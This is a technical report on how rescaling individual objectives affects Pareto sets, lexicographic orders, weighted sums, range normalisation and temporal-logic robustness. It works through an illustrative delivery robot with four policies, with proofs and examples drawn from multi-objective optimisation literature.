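# Invariance of Pareto and lexicographic specifications to rescaling of individual objectives

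## Objectives, dominance, priority orders and weighted sums

The designer of an autonomous system usually has several objectives for it. A truck controller should be safe, quick and energy-efficient; a reservoir controller should generate power, supply farms with water and prevent floods. When no option is best on every objective, the designer has to specify how to compare options across objectives. The most common specification is a weighted sum, which multiplies the value of each objective by a weight and adds the results into one score. Two other specifications keep the objectives separate. Under Pareto dominance, one option ranks above another only if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A lexicographic, or priority, order compares options on the most important objective first and uses later objectives only to break ties, just as a dictionary uses the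 second letter only to order words that share the first.

The scale for each of these numbers is often a matter of choice. Energy can be measured in joules or kilowatt-hours, and safety as the rate of accidents or the average distance between them. Changing the scale doesn't change the system, but it can change which option comes out best if the specification depends on the sizes of the numbers as well as their order. Weighted sums depend on the sizes, while Pareto dominance and lexicographic orders depend only on how the options are ordered on each objective.

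### Policies, rewards and value vectors

Much of the work on systems with several objectives belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The chapter *Introduction* in Sutton and Barto's textbook defines a policy as a mapping from the situations an agent perceives to the actions it takes, which may give a probability for each action. A reward is a single number the agent receives after each step, and a value is the total reward it can expect from some point onward. In an example from a later chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a robot that collects empty cans in an office receives +1 for each can and −3 each time its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it.

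The overall scale of these two numbers is arbitrary. With +10 and −30, every policy's total is multiplied by ten, so the best policy is still the best. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) states the general lemma that, for a task that runs forever and in which later rewards count for less, the optimal policy stays the same if the designer multiplies the reward by a positive constant or adds the same constant at every step. Multiplication scales every policy's total by the same factor, and addition shifts every total by the same amount. Changing the ratio between the two numbers, however, can change the best policy. At −3, a rescue cancels three cans, but at −30, with cans still worth +1, the robot might do better never to search on a low battery. The ratio is an exchange rate for how much of one objective the designer would give up for one unit of another, and nothing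 about cans or batteries fixes it at three.

Designers often find such numbers by trial. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe how this works for a reservoir. The designer assigns a large penalty to a flood, a positive reward to power output and a negative reward to each time step with unmet irrigation demand, then runs the learner, looks at the resulting policy, and changes the numbers until the behaviour is acceptable. They object that the designer sees only the few policies that the trials happen to produce, and that engineers must guess the preferences of someone else, such as a government. A single total also makes behaviour hard to explain. If a household robot breaks a vase, an engineer who asks why it did not swerve may learn only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. With separate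 totals, the engineer could have learned that swerving would almost certainly have spared the vase but made a collision with the family dog 0.5% more likely.

The alternative is to give the agent a list of rewards at each step, one for each objective. In the formulation of Hayes and colleagues, a policy π then has the value

V(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where each r is a list of two or more numbers, E is the average over everything that chance may bring, and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The result is itself a list, V(π) = (V₁(π), V₂(π), …), the value vector of the policy. Neither dominance nor a priority order requires the entries to be discounted sums. An objective, in what follows, is any number attached to each policy or outcome, higher being better unless stated otherwise; a long-run rate or a probability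 will do.

Each objective's reward has its own scale. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, give the example of a vacuuming robot. Its task completion may be measured in square feet cleaned, its energy use in kilowatt-hours, and the wear on its motors in newtons or newton-metres. To choose sensible weights, the designer has to know how large each of these numbers tends to be, as well as which objectives matter more.

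Some rewards have no physical unit. Developers of language models often train a second model, a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and then use its scores as rewards. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that the usual statistical model of such comparisons depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the fit to the data, so the zero point is arbitrary for each prompt. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores also preserves the ranking of answers to a prompt.

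### A delivery robot with four policies

This report uses the following example throughout. A delivery robot has four available policies, and its designer cares about two objectives: deliveries per hour, and the probability p that a trip has no collision. The figures are illustrative.

| Policy | Deliveries per hour | Probability p of no collision on a trip |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.90 |
| B | 6 | 0.96 |
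| C | 2 | 0.99 |
| D | 5 | 0.94 |

A has the value vector (10, 0.90), B has (6, 0.96), and so on. Similar trade-offs arise in real systems. For example, *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) trains a controller for heavy vehicles that must trade safety against time and energy.

### Pareto dominance and the Pareto set

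Policy π dominates policy π′ if

Vᵢ(π) ≥ Vᵢ(π′) for every objective i, and Vⱼ(π) > Vⱼ(π′) for at least one objective j.

In the example, B dominates D, because 6 exceeds 5 and 0.96 exceeds 0.94. Dominance ranks none of the other five pairs, because each includes A, which makes the most deliveries but has the most collisions, or C, which has the fewest collisions but makes the fewest deliveries. This is why Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, speak of a partial order, in which many pairs of value vectors have no ranking without some further statement of preference.

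The Pareto set consists of the options that no available option dominates, here A, B and C. Within it, any gain on one objective comes with a loss on another. Membership depends on which other options are available. If B became unavailable, nothing would dominate D, and the Pareto set would be A, C and D. *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* (Auger, Brockhoff and colleagues, 2026) and *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) call the options the Pareto set and their value vectors the Pareto front, while Hayes and colleagues use "Pareto front" for the policies as well. The distinction is useful because a change of scale changes the value vectors, and therefore the front, but whether it changes the set of policies is a separate question.

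### Lexicographic order

Number the objectives by importance, the most important first. Policy π ranks above π′ lexicographically if there is an objective i such that

Vⱼ(π) = Vⱼ(π′) for every j < i, and Vᵢ(π) > Vᵢ(π′).

A lexicographic order ranks two policies by the first objective on which they differ, regardless of later objectives. *Beyond the Lower Bound* (2025), a paper on choosing among options with uncertain rewards, gives the example of an option with expected rewards (5, 5, 2), which ranks above one with (5, 4, 8). The first entries tie and the second entries decide the ranking, so the large advantage on the third has no effect. Unlike dominance, this is a complete order, so any two options can be compared, and they tie only if their value vectors are identical.

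The robot's policies rank C, B, D, A with safety first and A, B, D, C with deliveries first. The second objective plays no part in either ranking, since no two policies tie on the first. With safety first, C ranks above B because its probability of a trip without collision is 0.03 higher, even though it makes four fewer deliveries per hour. C would still rank above B if the difference were 0.0001, because a strict priority order has no finite exchange rate between the first objective and the second.

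*Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) formulates lexicographic optimisation with two objectives as two steps, first finding all the options that are best on the first objective, then choosing the best of these on the second. The solution always lies in the Pareto set, because any policy that dominated it would be better on the first objective where the two differ and would therefore rank higher. For the same reason, B ranks above D in both of the robot's rankings.

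### Weighted sums

A weighted sum gives each policy the score w₁V₁(π) + w₂V₂(π) + …, with fixed, usually positive weights. Hayes and colleagues explain a weight as the amount that one unit of its objective contributes to the score. The meaning of a weight therefore depends on the objective's unit, even when the designer writes the weight as a bare number. Hayes and colleagues also require the weights to sum to 1, which is a convention, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking.

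Give each delivery per hour a weight of 1 and let the weight on p vary:

| Weight on p | A | B | C | D | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55 | 54 | 51.5 | 52 | A |
| 100 | 100 | 102 | 101 | 99 | B |
| 200 | 190 | 198 | 200 | 193 | C |

At a weight of 100, the designer would give up one delivery per hour for an increase of 0.01 in p. This exchange rate is the same everywhere on the scale, whether p rises from 0.90 to 0.91 or from 0.98 to 0.99. D never has the highest weighted sum with positive weights, because B is better on both objectives. An option in the Pareto set is called supported if it has the highest weighted sum for some non-negative weights, not all zero. A, B and C are all supported on these two scales. In general, some options in the Pareto set may not be supported, and Tercan and Prabhu list this limited reach as one drawback of weighted sums.

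The same authors think weighted sums are suitable when the objectives are comparable quantities, for example when all of them are amounts of money. Their examples of incomparable quantities are money, time and carbon emissions. A weighted sum presupposes that the objectives are commensurable, meaning that amounts of them can be compared on one scale, because the weights convert every objective into units of one score. *LPPG-RL* (2025), which proposes a training method for strict priorities, makes the more practical complaint that weights require considerable domain knowledge and a great deal of tuning. The paper adds that methods which vary the weights to map out the Pareto front are a slow way to find a lexicographic optimum, because they need a dense and accurate sample of the front before anyone can pick out the optimum.

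### A second scale for safety

If each trip under a given policy has the same chance of a collision, 1 − p, independently of earlier trips, the average number of trips up to and including the first collision is 1/(1 − p). For A, this is 1/0.10, or 10 trips.

| Policy | Deliveries per hour | Probability p of no collision | Mean number of trips to a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.90 | 10 |
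| B | 6 | 0.96 | 25 |
| C | 2 | 0.99 | 100 |
| D | 5 | 0.94 | 16.7 |

Both scales are natural. A pedestrian sharing a pavement with the robot would want the probability for that trip, and a manager budgeting for repairs would want the mean number of trips between collisions. For a fixed policy, each number determines the other. For example, a mean of 25 trips gives p = 1 − 1/25 = 0.96. The order of the policies is the same on both scales, because a larger p makes 1 − p smaller and 1/(1 − p) larger.

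The spacing of A, B and C differs between the two scales. The step from A to B is twice as large as the step from B to C on the probability scale (0.06 against 0.03), but a fifth as large on the scale of trips (15 against 75).

Kinds of rescaling differ in whether they always preserve the relative spacing of an objective's values. A unit change multiplies an objective by a positive constant, as when p becomes a percentage. An affine rescaling multiplies by a positive constant and adds a constant, as when the designer counts deliveries above or below a target of five per hour. A strictly increasing transformation is any function φ with φ(x) > φ(y) whenever x > y. Every unit change is an affine rescaling, and every affine rescaling is strictly increasing, but the change from p to 1/(1 − p) is strictly increasing without being affine. An affine rescaling preserves the ratio between steps, so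 it cannot turn steps in the proportion 2 to 1 into steps in the proportion 1 to 5. A separate rescaling applies a strictly increasing function to each objective individually, and the functions may differ.

Measurement theory similarly classifies scales by the transformations they allow. In Narens (1981), a ratio scale allows only multiplication by a positive constant. An interval scale also allows adding a constant, and an ordinal scale allows every strictly monotonic transformation with the same range.

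| Kind of rescaling | Form, with a > 0 | What it preserves | Kind of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit change | ax | ratios | ratio |
| Affine rescaling | ax + b | ratios of differences | interval |
| Strictly increasing transformation | φ(x) | order | ordinal |

A specification is invariant under a kind of rescaling if its result stays the same without any change to the specification. It is equivariant if the result stays the same provided that the designer converts the specification's constants to the new scale. For example, suppose a rule allows the robot to use only policies with a p of at least 0.95, so B and C qualify. On the scale of trips, the threshold becomes 20 and B and C still qualify, so the rule is equivariant. It is not invariant, because all four policies would pass if the designer changed the scale but kept the threshold at 0.95.

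A claim of invariance must also specify the kind of rescaling. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove that their method of training on several rewards preserves the ranking of outputs under positive affine rescaling of each reward. Auger and colleagues prove a much stronger property for the Pareto set, invariance under all strictly increasing transformations.

*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) describes the psychologist S. S. Stevens's argument that, because inches and centimetres are equally legitimate units of length, an analyst should use only statistics that remain valid when data are converted from one legitimate scale to another. We can apply the same test to specifications. A designer who works from the probabilities and one who works from the mean numbers of trips have the same information about policies A, B, C and D, so the question is which specifications,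 written once and applied to either column, give both designers the same answer.

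## Why Pareto dominance and lexicographic orders survive separate rescaling

Both proofs of invariance use the fact that applying a strictly increasing function to an objective never changes which of two policies is better on that objective, or whether they tie.

### The two proofs

Let φ be a strictly increasing function, and let x and y be two values of one objective. By definition, x > y implies φ(x) > φ(y), and x < y implies φ(x) < φ(y). If x = y, then φ(x) = φ(y) because φ is a function. One of these three cases always holds, and their conclusions exclude one another, so the converses also hold. Therefore x > y if and only if φ(x) > φ(y), and x ≥ y if and only if φ(x) ≥ φ(y).

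Now apply a strictly increasing function φᵢ to each objective Vᵢ. After the rescaling, policy π dominates π′ if

φᵢ(Vᵢ(π)) ≥ φᵢ(Vᵢ(π′)) for every i, and φⱼ(Vⱼ(π)) > φⱼ(Vⱼ(π′)) for at least one j.

We can remove φ from each of these inequalities without changing whether it holds, which leaves the original definition of dominance. Rescaling therefore doesn't change which options dominate which. The Pareto set depends only on these dominance relations and on which options are available, so it stays the same, although the Pareto front moves.

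For the lexicographic order, suppose π ranks above π′ because they tie on every objective before the i-th and π is better on the i-th. The functions φⱼ with j < i preserve the ties, and φᵢ preserves the advantage, so π still ranks above π′. Since this holds for every such pair, rescaling leaves the whole ranking unchanged.

The functions need not be continuous, and they only have to be strictly increasing on the values that the available options take. The proofs cover only functions applied to each policy's overall value, after the individual rewards have been averaged or added.

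We can rescale both objectives in the robot example. We replace the safety probability p with the mean number of trips to a collision, 1/(1 − p), and the speed of s deliveries per hour with the time per delivery, 60/s minutes, adding a minus sign so that higher is still better.

| Policy | Deliveries per hour | Minus minutes per delivery | Probability p | Mean trips to a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
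| A | 10 | −6 | 0.90 | 10 |
| B | 6 | −10 | 0.96 | 25 |
| C | 2 | −30 | 0.99 | 100 |
| D | 5 | −12 | 0.94 | 16.7 |

B still dominates D, since −10 exceeds −12 and 25 exceeds 16.7. Dominance ranks no other pair, so the Pareto set is still A, B and C. The priority order is also still C, B, D, A with safety first and A, B, D, C with speed first.

### Constraints may change even more freely

Auger and colleagues prove that the Pareto set is also invariant for problems with constraints. They write each inequality constraint as g ≤ 0 and each equality constraint as h = 0, and only options that satisfy all the constraints are available. The designer may apply to g any sign-preserving transformation, meaning a function τ with τ(x) > 0 if and only if x > 0, and to h any function that is zero at zero and nowhere else, such as squaring. Neither change affects which options satisfy the constraints, so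 the proofs for dominance and the lexicographic order apply to the same set of options as before.

A sign-preserving function doesn't have to be increasing. Suppose the robot's p must be at least 0.95, so g = 0.95 − p, which is 0.05 for A, −0.01 for B, −0.04 for C and 0.01 for D. The designer could replace every positive value with 1 and every other value with 0, keeping only a record of failure or success, and the Pareto set would still be B and C. The same replacement in the safety objective would make B tie with C, and A with D.

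Converting this threshold to 20 trips, as in the earlier example, also preserves the sign. Leaving the threshold at 0.95 when the objective is measured in trips does not preserve it, because 0.95 − 1/(1 − p) is negative for all four policies.

### Rounding and penalties

The functions have to be strictly increasing. Auger and colleagues note that if they are only non-decreasing, x ≤ y still implies φ(x) ≤ φ(y), but the converse can fail. Different values may become equal, as happens with rounding. When safety is rounded to one decimal place, B and C score 1.0 and A and D score 0.9. B now dominates C, because they tie on safety and B makes more deliveries. A dominates D for the same reason. The Pareto set shrinks to A and B, and the safety-first order changes from C, B, D, A to B, C, A, D.

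Rounding can also remove dominance. A policy with 6 deliveries per hour and a p of 0.97 dominates B on the exact figures, but after rounding the two have identical value vectors. Clipping an objective at a threshold can create ties in the same way. Rounding to two decimal places is harmless for these four policies because it leaves their values unchanged.

Each rescaling function must also depend on only one objective. Suppose the designer deducts a penalty for collisions from the speed objective, replacing s with s − 100(1 − p). For any fixed p, the new objective is strictly increasing in s, but it also depends on p, so it does not meet this requirement.

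| Policy | Deliveries per hour s | Penalty 100(1 − p) | Speed after penalty | Probability p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.96 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| D | 5 | 6 | −1 | 0.94 |

B and C now both dominate A. The Pareto set is B and C, even though safety is still a separate objective and the designer has stated no weights. The new speed column equals the earlier weighted sum (with a weight of 100 on p) minus 100, so it contains the same exchange rate.

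The Pareto set therefore depends on the penalty coefficient. B begins to dominate A when the coefficient reaches about 67, and C begins to dominate B at about 133. At 200, C is best on both objectives and is the only policy in the Pareto set. Pareto dominance avoids exchange rates only if no objective already contains one.

### The converse for dominance

Some transformations that mix objectives preserve the Pareto set for a particular set of options. For example, with a penalty coefficient of 50 instead of 100, the speeds of A, B, C and D after the penalty are 5, 4, 1.5 and 2, and the Pareto set is still A, B and C. Neussel and Stein (2025), in *On image space transformations in multiobjective optimization*, characterise the transformations that preserve the Pareto set for any set of options.

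They consider a reversible map Φ from value vectors to value vectors. Their first result is that Φ preserves the Pareto set of every problem if and only if it preserves dominance in both directions, meaning that v dominates v′ exactly when Φ(v) dominates Φ(v′). If this fails for any pair, a problem with just those two options has a different Pareto set before and after the transformation. For the coefficient of 50, one such pair is (10, 0.90) and (6, 0.99). Neither dominates the other at first, but the penalty changes their speeds to 5 and 5.5, so the second then dominates.

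The main theorem also assumes that Φ maps one open box onto another and that both Φ and its inverse have continuous derivatives. An open box contains every combination of values from a given open interval for each objective. Under these assumptions, Φ preserves dominance in both directions only if it rescales each objective separately by a strictly increasing function and then possibly reorders the objectives.

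The proof has four steps and uses the Jacobian J of Φ, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which new objective i changes as old objective j rises.

1. A small increase in one old objective, with the others fixed, produces a value vector that dominates the original. No new objective may fall as a result, so J has no negative entries. The inverse of Φ also preserves dominance, so J⁻¹ has no negative entries either.
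2. Because J times J⁻¹ is the identity matrix, some combination of the columns of J, with non-negative coefficients, equals the vector with 1 in place j and 0 elsewhere. Nothing in this combination can cancel, so at least one column of J must have its only positive entry in place j. There are as many columns as places, so each column has exactly one positive entry, and no two columns have it in the same place.
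3. This pattern is the same throughout the box. The entries of J vary continuously, so a column could switch its positive entry from one place to another only by passing through a point where the whole column is zero. J would have no inverse there.
4. Each new objective therefore responds to only one old objective, and always with a positive slope.

The penalty fails at the first step. With speed first and safety second, its Jacobian has rows (1, 100) and (0, 1). None of these entries is negative, so the penalty preserves every existing case of dominance. The inverse has rows (1, −100) and (0, 1), and its negative entry means that the penalty can add new cases. The penalty can therefore remove options from the Pareto set but never add any.

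This proof uses derivatives only for convenience. *Inferring Multidimensional Rates of Aging from Cross-Sectional Data* (2018), a machine-learning paper, has an earlier version of the theorem that requires continuous second derivatives. Lemmens, van Gaans and van Imhoff's *On the linearity of order-isomorphisms* (2019) requires no derivatives. It extends a result from Artstein-Avidan and Slomka's *Order isomorphisms in cones and a characterization of duality for ellipsoids* (2012) to infinitely many dimensions.

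For two objectives that take all non-negative values, Lemmens and colleagues first identify the axes from dominance alone. Of any two different vectors between (0, 0) and (3, 0), one dominates the other, because all of them have the form (x, 0). But (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie between (0, 0) and (3, 1), and neither dominates the other. A map that preserves dominance in both directions must therefore carry axes to axes. They then show that the effect of a step parallel to one axis doesn't depend on the position along the other, so the map rescales each objective separately, possibly swapping the two.

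### What a lexicographic order tolerates

The converse is specific to dominance. Neussel and Stein (2026) caution in *On supportedness-promoting image space transformations in multiobjective optimization* that transformations that preserve the best options under other orderings of value vectors need not act on each objective separately. The lexicographic order is one such ordering.

With two objectives, the first more important, a lexicographic order survives any transformation of the form

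(v₁, v₂) → (φ(v₁), ψ(v₁, v₂)),

where φ is strictly increasing and ψ is strictly increasing in v₂ for each fixed v₁. If two policies differ on the first objective, φ preserves their order and the second objective plays no part. If they tie on the first, both have the same v₁, so the same increasing function of v₂ applies to both. With more objectives, the rescaling of each may depend on all the more important ones.

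When safety comes first, the collision penalty rescales the less important objective, speed, by an amount that depends on the more important one, safety. Policies that tie on safety lose the same number of deliveries per hour (4 when p is 0.96), so the penalty never changes how the tie is broken. The order is still C, B, D, A, although the same penalty removed A from the Pareto set. When speed comes first, the rescaling of speed depends on the less important objective, and the ranking changes from A, B, D, C to B, C, A, D.

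Reordering the objectives does not affect Pareto dominance, which treats them all alike. Swapping two objectives generally changes a lexicographic order, and for the robot the swap moves C from first place to last.

### Trade-off bounds are not invariant

Even a separate rescaling changes how large the trade-offs between policies appear. Neussel and Stein study this through proper efficiency, a condition that Geoffrion introduced in 1968. An option in the Pareto set is properly efficient if there is a number K > 0 with the following property. Whenever another available option is better on some objective i, it is worse on some objective j, and

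(gain on objective i) / (loss on objective j) ≤ K.

The trade-off bound K excludes options at which a designer could make arbitrarily large gains on one objective for each unit lost on the others. When there are finitely many options, all those in the Pareto set are properly efficient, because there are only finitely many ratios to bound.

For B, the relevant alternatives are A and C. Moving from B to A gains 4 deliveries per hour and loses 0.06 in p, a ratio of about 67. Moving from B to C gains 0.03 in p and loses 4 deliveries per hour, a ratio of 0.0075. The smallest possible K for B is therefore about 67. If the designer counts deliveries per eight-hour day instead, moving to A gains 32 deliveries and the ratio is about 533, eight times as large. A designer who set a limit of 100 on K would accept B with the hourly figures and reject it with the daily ones. Neussel and Stein cite earlier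 work suggesting that practitioners may want to fix such limits in advance.

Their general formula uses the slopes of the rescaling functions. Let c_max be the largest slope that any of the functions has over the range of values its objective takes, and c_min the smallest. If K is a trade-off bound before the rescaling, then

K′ = (c_max / c_min) · K

is a trade-off bound after it, provided that c_min is above zero and c_max is finite. The reason is that the rescaling multiplies any gain by at most c_max and any loss by at least c_min. In the change from hours to days, the slopes are 8 for deliveries and 1 for safety, so the factor is 8, which is exactly the increase for B.

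The bound is valid but can be far from tight. When p is rescaled to the mean number of trips, the slope is 1/(1 − p)², which rises from 100 at A to 10,000 at C, while the slope for deliveries is 1. The formula therefore multiplies B's bound by 10,000, to about 667,000. The smallest bound for B on the new scale is 18.75, because moving to C gains 75 trips and loses 4 deliveries per hour, and 75/4 = 18.75.

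Neussel and Stein also give a sharper version that needs only the slopes at the option itself. When higher values are better, it applies if no function becomes steeper as its objective rises. The change back from trips to probabilities meets this condition, so the factor for B is 625 instead of 10,000.

If the slopes have no finite upper limit or come arbitrarily close to zero, options can lose their proper efficiency. Neussel and Stein give an example of each case, restated here so that higher is better. Options have the value vectors (x, −x), where x might be both output and the energy used to produce it. Any gain on one objective brings an equal loss on the other, so every option is properly efficient with K = 1. Replacing the second objective with 1/x, a strictly increasing transformation of −x with slope 1/x², changes the value vectors to (x, 1/x).

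- If x takes all values above 0 and up to 1, the slope grows without limit as x approaches 0. Moving from x = 0.5 to 0.01 gains 98 on the second objective for a loss of 0.49 on the first, a ratio of 200. Moving to 0.001 gives a ratio of 2,000, and there is no upper limit.
- If x takes all values from 1 upwards, the slope falls towards 0 as x grows. Moving from x = 2 to 100 gains 98 on the first objective for a loss of 0.49 on the second, again a ratio of 200, and larger values of x give larger ratios without limit.

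In both cases, every option is in the Pareto set before and after the rescaling, but is properly efficient only before it.

Rescaling objectives separately can also affect how well an algorithm finds the Pareto set. Auger and colleagues point out that raising the convex objective x² to a power below one half makes it non-convex, which can make the problem much harder for some algorithms. *Exploration of Pareto-preserving Search Space Transformations in Multi-objective Test Functions* (2026) reports an experiment that applied strictly increasing transformations to the objectives of a standard test problem, ran NSGA-II on it, and assessed the results on the original scale. NSGA-II is a widely used evolutionary algorithm that, when dominance doesn't separate candidates, prefers those with few close neighbours in objective values. Under the most extreme transformations, NSGA-II covered clearly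 less of the Pareto front than it did without them, and the parts it missed depended on the transformation.

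## What rescaling does to weighted sums, minimums and multi-reward training

Changing an objective's units can change which policy a weighted sum picks, and so can a curved transformation, meaning one that is strictly increasing but not affine. The designer can always undo a unit change by adjusting a weight, but after a curved transformation there can be a policy that no choice of weights will pick.

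### Reweighting and reshaping

With weights of 1 on deliveries per hour and 100 on p, B has the highest score, 102. If the designer counts deliveries per eight-hour day but keeps the weights, the scores become 170 for A, 144 for B, 115 for C and 134 for D, so A wins. Lowering the weight on deliveries to 1/8 restores the original scores, because one more delivery per hour is eight more per day. Adding a constant to an objective shifts every score equally and needs no correction. Weighted sums are therefore equivariant under affine rescaling, meaning that the ranking stays the same if the designer adjusts the weights to match the new units.

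Only the ratio between the weights matters, so we can set the speed weight to 1 and call the safety weight w. B beats A if 6 + 0.96w > 10 + 0.90w, and it beats C if 6 + 0.96w > 2 + 0.99w. The same comparisons give very different conditions on the scale of trips.

| Scale for safety | B beats A if w is | B beats C if w is |
|---|---|---|
| Probability p of no collision | above 66.7 | below 133.3 |
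| Mean number of trips to a collision | above 0.267 | below 0.053 |

On the probability scale, B wins for every w between 66.7 and 133.3. On the scale of trips, w would have to be both above 0.267 and below 0.053, so B can't win under any weights. At w = 66.7 or 133.3 on the probability scale, two policies tie. In *Trade-off Invariance for Weighted Scalarizations in Multi-Objective Optimization*, Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026) prove that such ties between different value vectors are rare. With two objectives, they occur at most at countably many weight ratios, however many options there are.

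Plotting each policy as a point, with speed on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, shows why B drops out. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights determine its slope. Increasing the sum moves the line outwards, and the winner is the last point it touches. That point must be on the edge of the convex hull, the region that a rubber band would enclose if stretched around all the points.

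The midpoint of the segment from A to C has a speed of 6 deliveries per hour, the same as B. On the probability scale, safety is 0.945 at the midpoint and 0.96 at B, so B lies above the segment and is a corner of the hull. On the scale of trips, safety is 55 at the midpoint and only 25 at B, so B lies below the segment. The midpoint's score is the average of the scores of A and C. If safety has a positive weight, B scores less than this average, so at least one of A and C scores higher than B. If safety has no weight, A scores highest because it is the fastest. A curved rescaling can move B across the segment in this way, but an affine one can't, because it keeps straight lines straight.

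Whether an option is supported therefore depends on the scale as well as on the options. When there are finitely many policies, a suitable scale makes any chosen member of the Pareto set win:

1. Replace each value x by −e^(−kx), a strictly increasing transformation for any k > 0.
2. Give objective i the weight e^(kvᵢ), where vᵢ is the chosen policy's original value on it. With m objectives, the chosen policy then scores −m.
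3. Any policy with a different value vector is worse on some objective, by an amount d, because otherwise it would dominate the chosen one. Its score is below −e^(kd), which is less than −m once k is large enough.

The transformation e^(kx) has the opposite effect. For large k, only policies that are best on some objective remain supported. For the robot, these are A and C.

Designers make a choice of this kind whenever they decide between maximising a rate and minimising its reciprocal. Suppose the robot's designer minimises a weighted sum of minutes per delivery and the probability of a collision, which are (6, 0.10) for A, (10, 0.04) for B and (30, 0.01) for C. With a weight of 1 on minutes, B has the lowest total if the weight on collision probability is between 66.7 and 667. If the designer instead maximises a weighted sum of deliveries per hour and trips per collision, which are the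 reciprocals of the same numbers up to a constant factor, no choice of weights selects B.

Helfrich, Herzel and colleagues (2023), in *Using Scalarizations for the Approximation of Multiobjective Optimization Problems*, describe a general difference between minimisation and maximisation with weighted sums. When all objectives are positive costs, then for any given option, minimising some weighted sum finds an option whose costs are each at most a fixed multiple of the given option's. If each of the m costs is weighted by 1/cᵢ, where cᵢ is its value for the given option, that option scores m. The option with the lowest score therefore has no cost above m times cᵢ. This guarantee doesn't hold for maximisation, because an enormous value on one objective can make up for a value near zero on another. Helfrich and colleagues show that this is a limitation of the scoring rule, since other rules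 approximate maximisation problems just as well after a suitable transformation.

### Normalising by the range

Designers often try to avoid the problem of units by putting every objective on a common scale first. Tu, Kantas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities*, describe a linear transformation of the attainable values to the interval from 0 to 1 as a common step before scoring. Each value x becomes

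(x − lowest) / (highest − lowest),

where the lowest and highest values are those among the available options. An affine rescaling changes the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so it has no effect. Equal weights then seem neutral, and for the robot they pick B. But suppose a fifth policy becomes available, with one delivery per hour and a p of 0.50. All four existing policies dominate it.

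| Policy | Normalised speed | Normalised safety | Sum | Sum after adding the fifth policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.82 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| C | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| D | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 1.34 |

A now wins, although A and B have not changed and no sensible designer would use the new policy. Normalisation divides each weight by the range of its objective. With four policies, the ranges are 8 deliveries and 0.09, so equal weights make the safety weight 8/0.09, or about 89, times the speed weight. This ratio lies inside the interval for B. With the fifth policy, the ranges are 9 deliveries and 0.49, and the ratio falls to about 18.

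Taking the range over the Pareto set alone excludes dominated policies, but the winner still depends on which other policies are in the set. If the fifth policy made 11 deliveries per hour with a p of 0.50, no policy would dominate it. The ranges would again be 9 and 0.49, and A would win. An algorithm that is still searching for the Pareto set has to estimate these ranges. He, Ishibuchi and colleagues warn in *A Survey of Normalization Methods in Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms* that inaccurate estimates can make the results worse.

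Normalisation can still help a search. *Preference-Based Nonlinear Normalization for Multiobjective Optimization* tests SPEA2, an evolutionary algorithm based on dominance, on three standard problems modified so that one objective ranges from 0 to 1,000 and the other from 0 to 1. Without normalisation, SPEA2 spread its candidates almost entirely according to the first objective, because differences on the second were too small to affect the distances between candidates. Over 51 runs on each problem, it scored significantly worse on all three than with the paper's normalisation method, though the gap on the first problem was small (0.700 against 0.704 on a measure of how much of the space the candidates dominate).

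Their method also allows curved normalisation, which they use to express a preference. For a car buyer, they replace each price with the proportion of cars on the market that cost that much or less. Candidates spaced evenly on the new scale are concentrated at the prices where most cars are sold.

Policies can also be scored by rank. If the best of the four policies on each objective gets 4 points, the second gets 3 and so on, B has a total of 6, A and C have 5, and D has 4. These totals are the same whether speed is measured in deliveries or minutes, and whether the other objective is measured in probabilities or trips, because ranks don't change under any separate rescaling. The totals do depend on which policies are available. Adding two policies that A dominates, with 7 and 8 deliveries per hour and a p of 0.50 and 0.51, puts two more places between A and B on speed, and A then leads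 B by 9 points to 8.

### Minimums and temporal-logic robustness

A designer can judge a system by its weakest objective instead of adding the objectives together. Engineers score requirements this way in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for conditions on quantities that vary over time, such as "always keep at least 1 m from people and always tilt by less than 15 degrees". The robustness of a single condition is the margin by which the system meets it, and it is negative if the system fails. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) sets out the standard definition, in which the robustness of two conditions is the smaller of their margins if they are joined by "and" and the larger if they are joined by "or". For "always", the robustness is the smallest margin over time.

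The smaller margin depends on the units. Here are two runs of a robot that both meet the example requirement:

| Run | Distance margin | Tilt margin | Robustness in metres and degrees | Robustness in centimetres and degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 m | 5° | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 m | 4° | 3 | 4 |

Distance determines both scores when it is measured in metres, and the second run ranks higher, but switching to centimetres makes tilt determine both scores and puts the first run ahead. The sign of each score stays the same, because multiplying a margin by a positive number doesn't change its sign, and the smaller of two margins is positive only if both are. Since a positive score means the system meets the requirement and a negative score means it violates it, a change of units can't turn success into failure and can only alter the ranking among successes or among failures.

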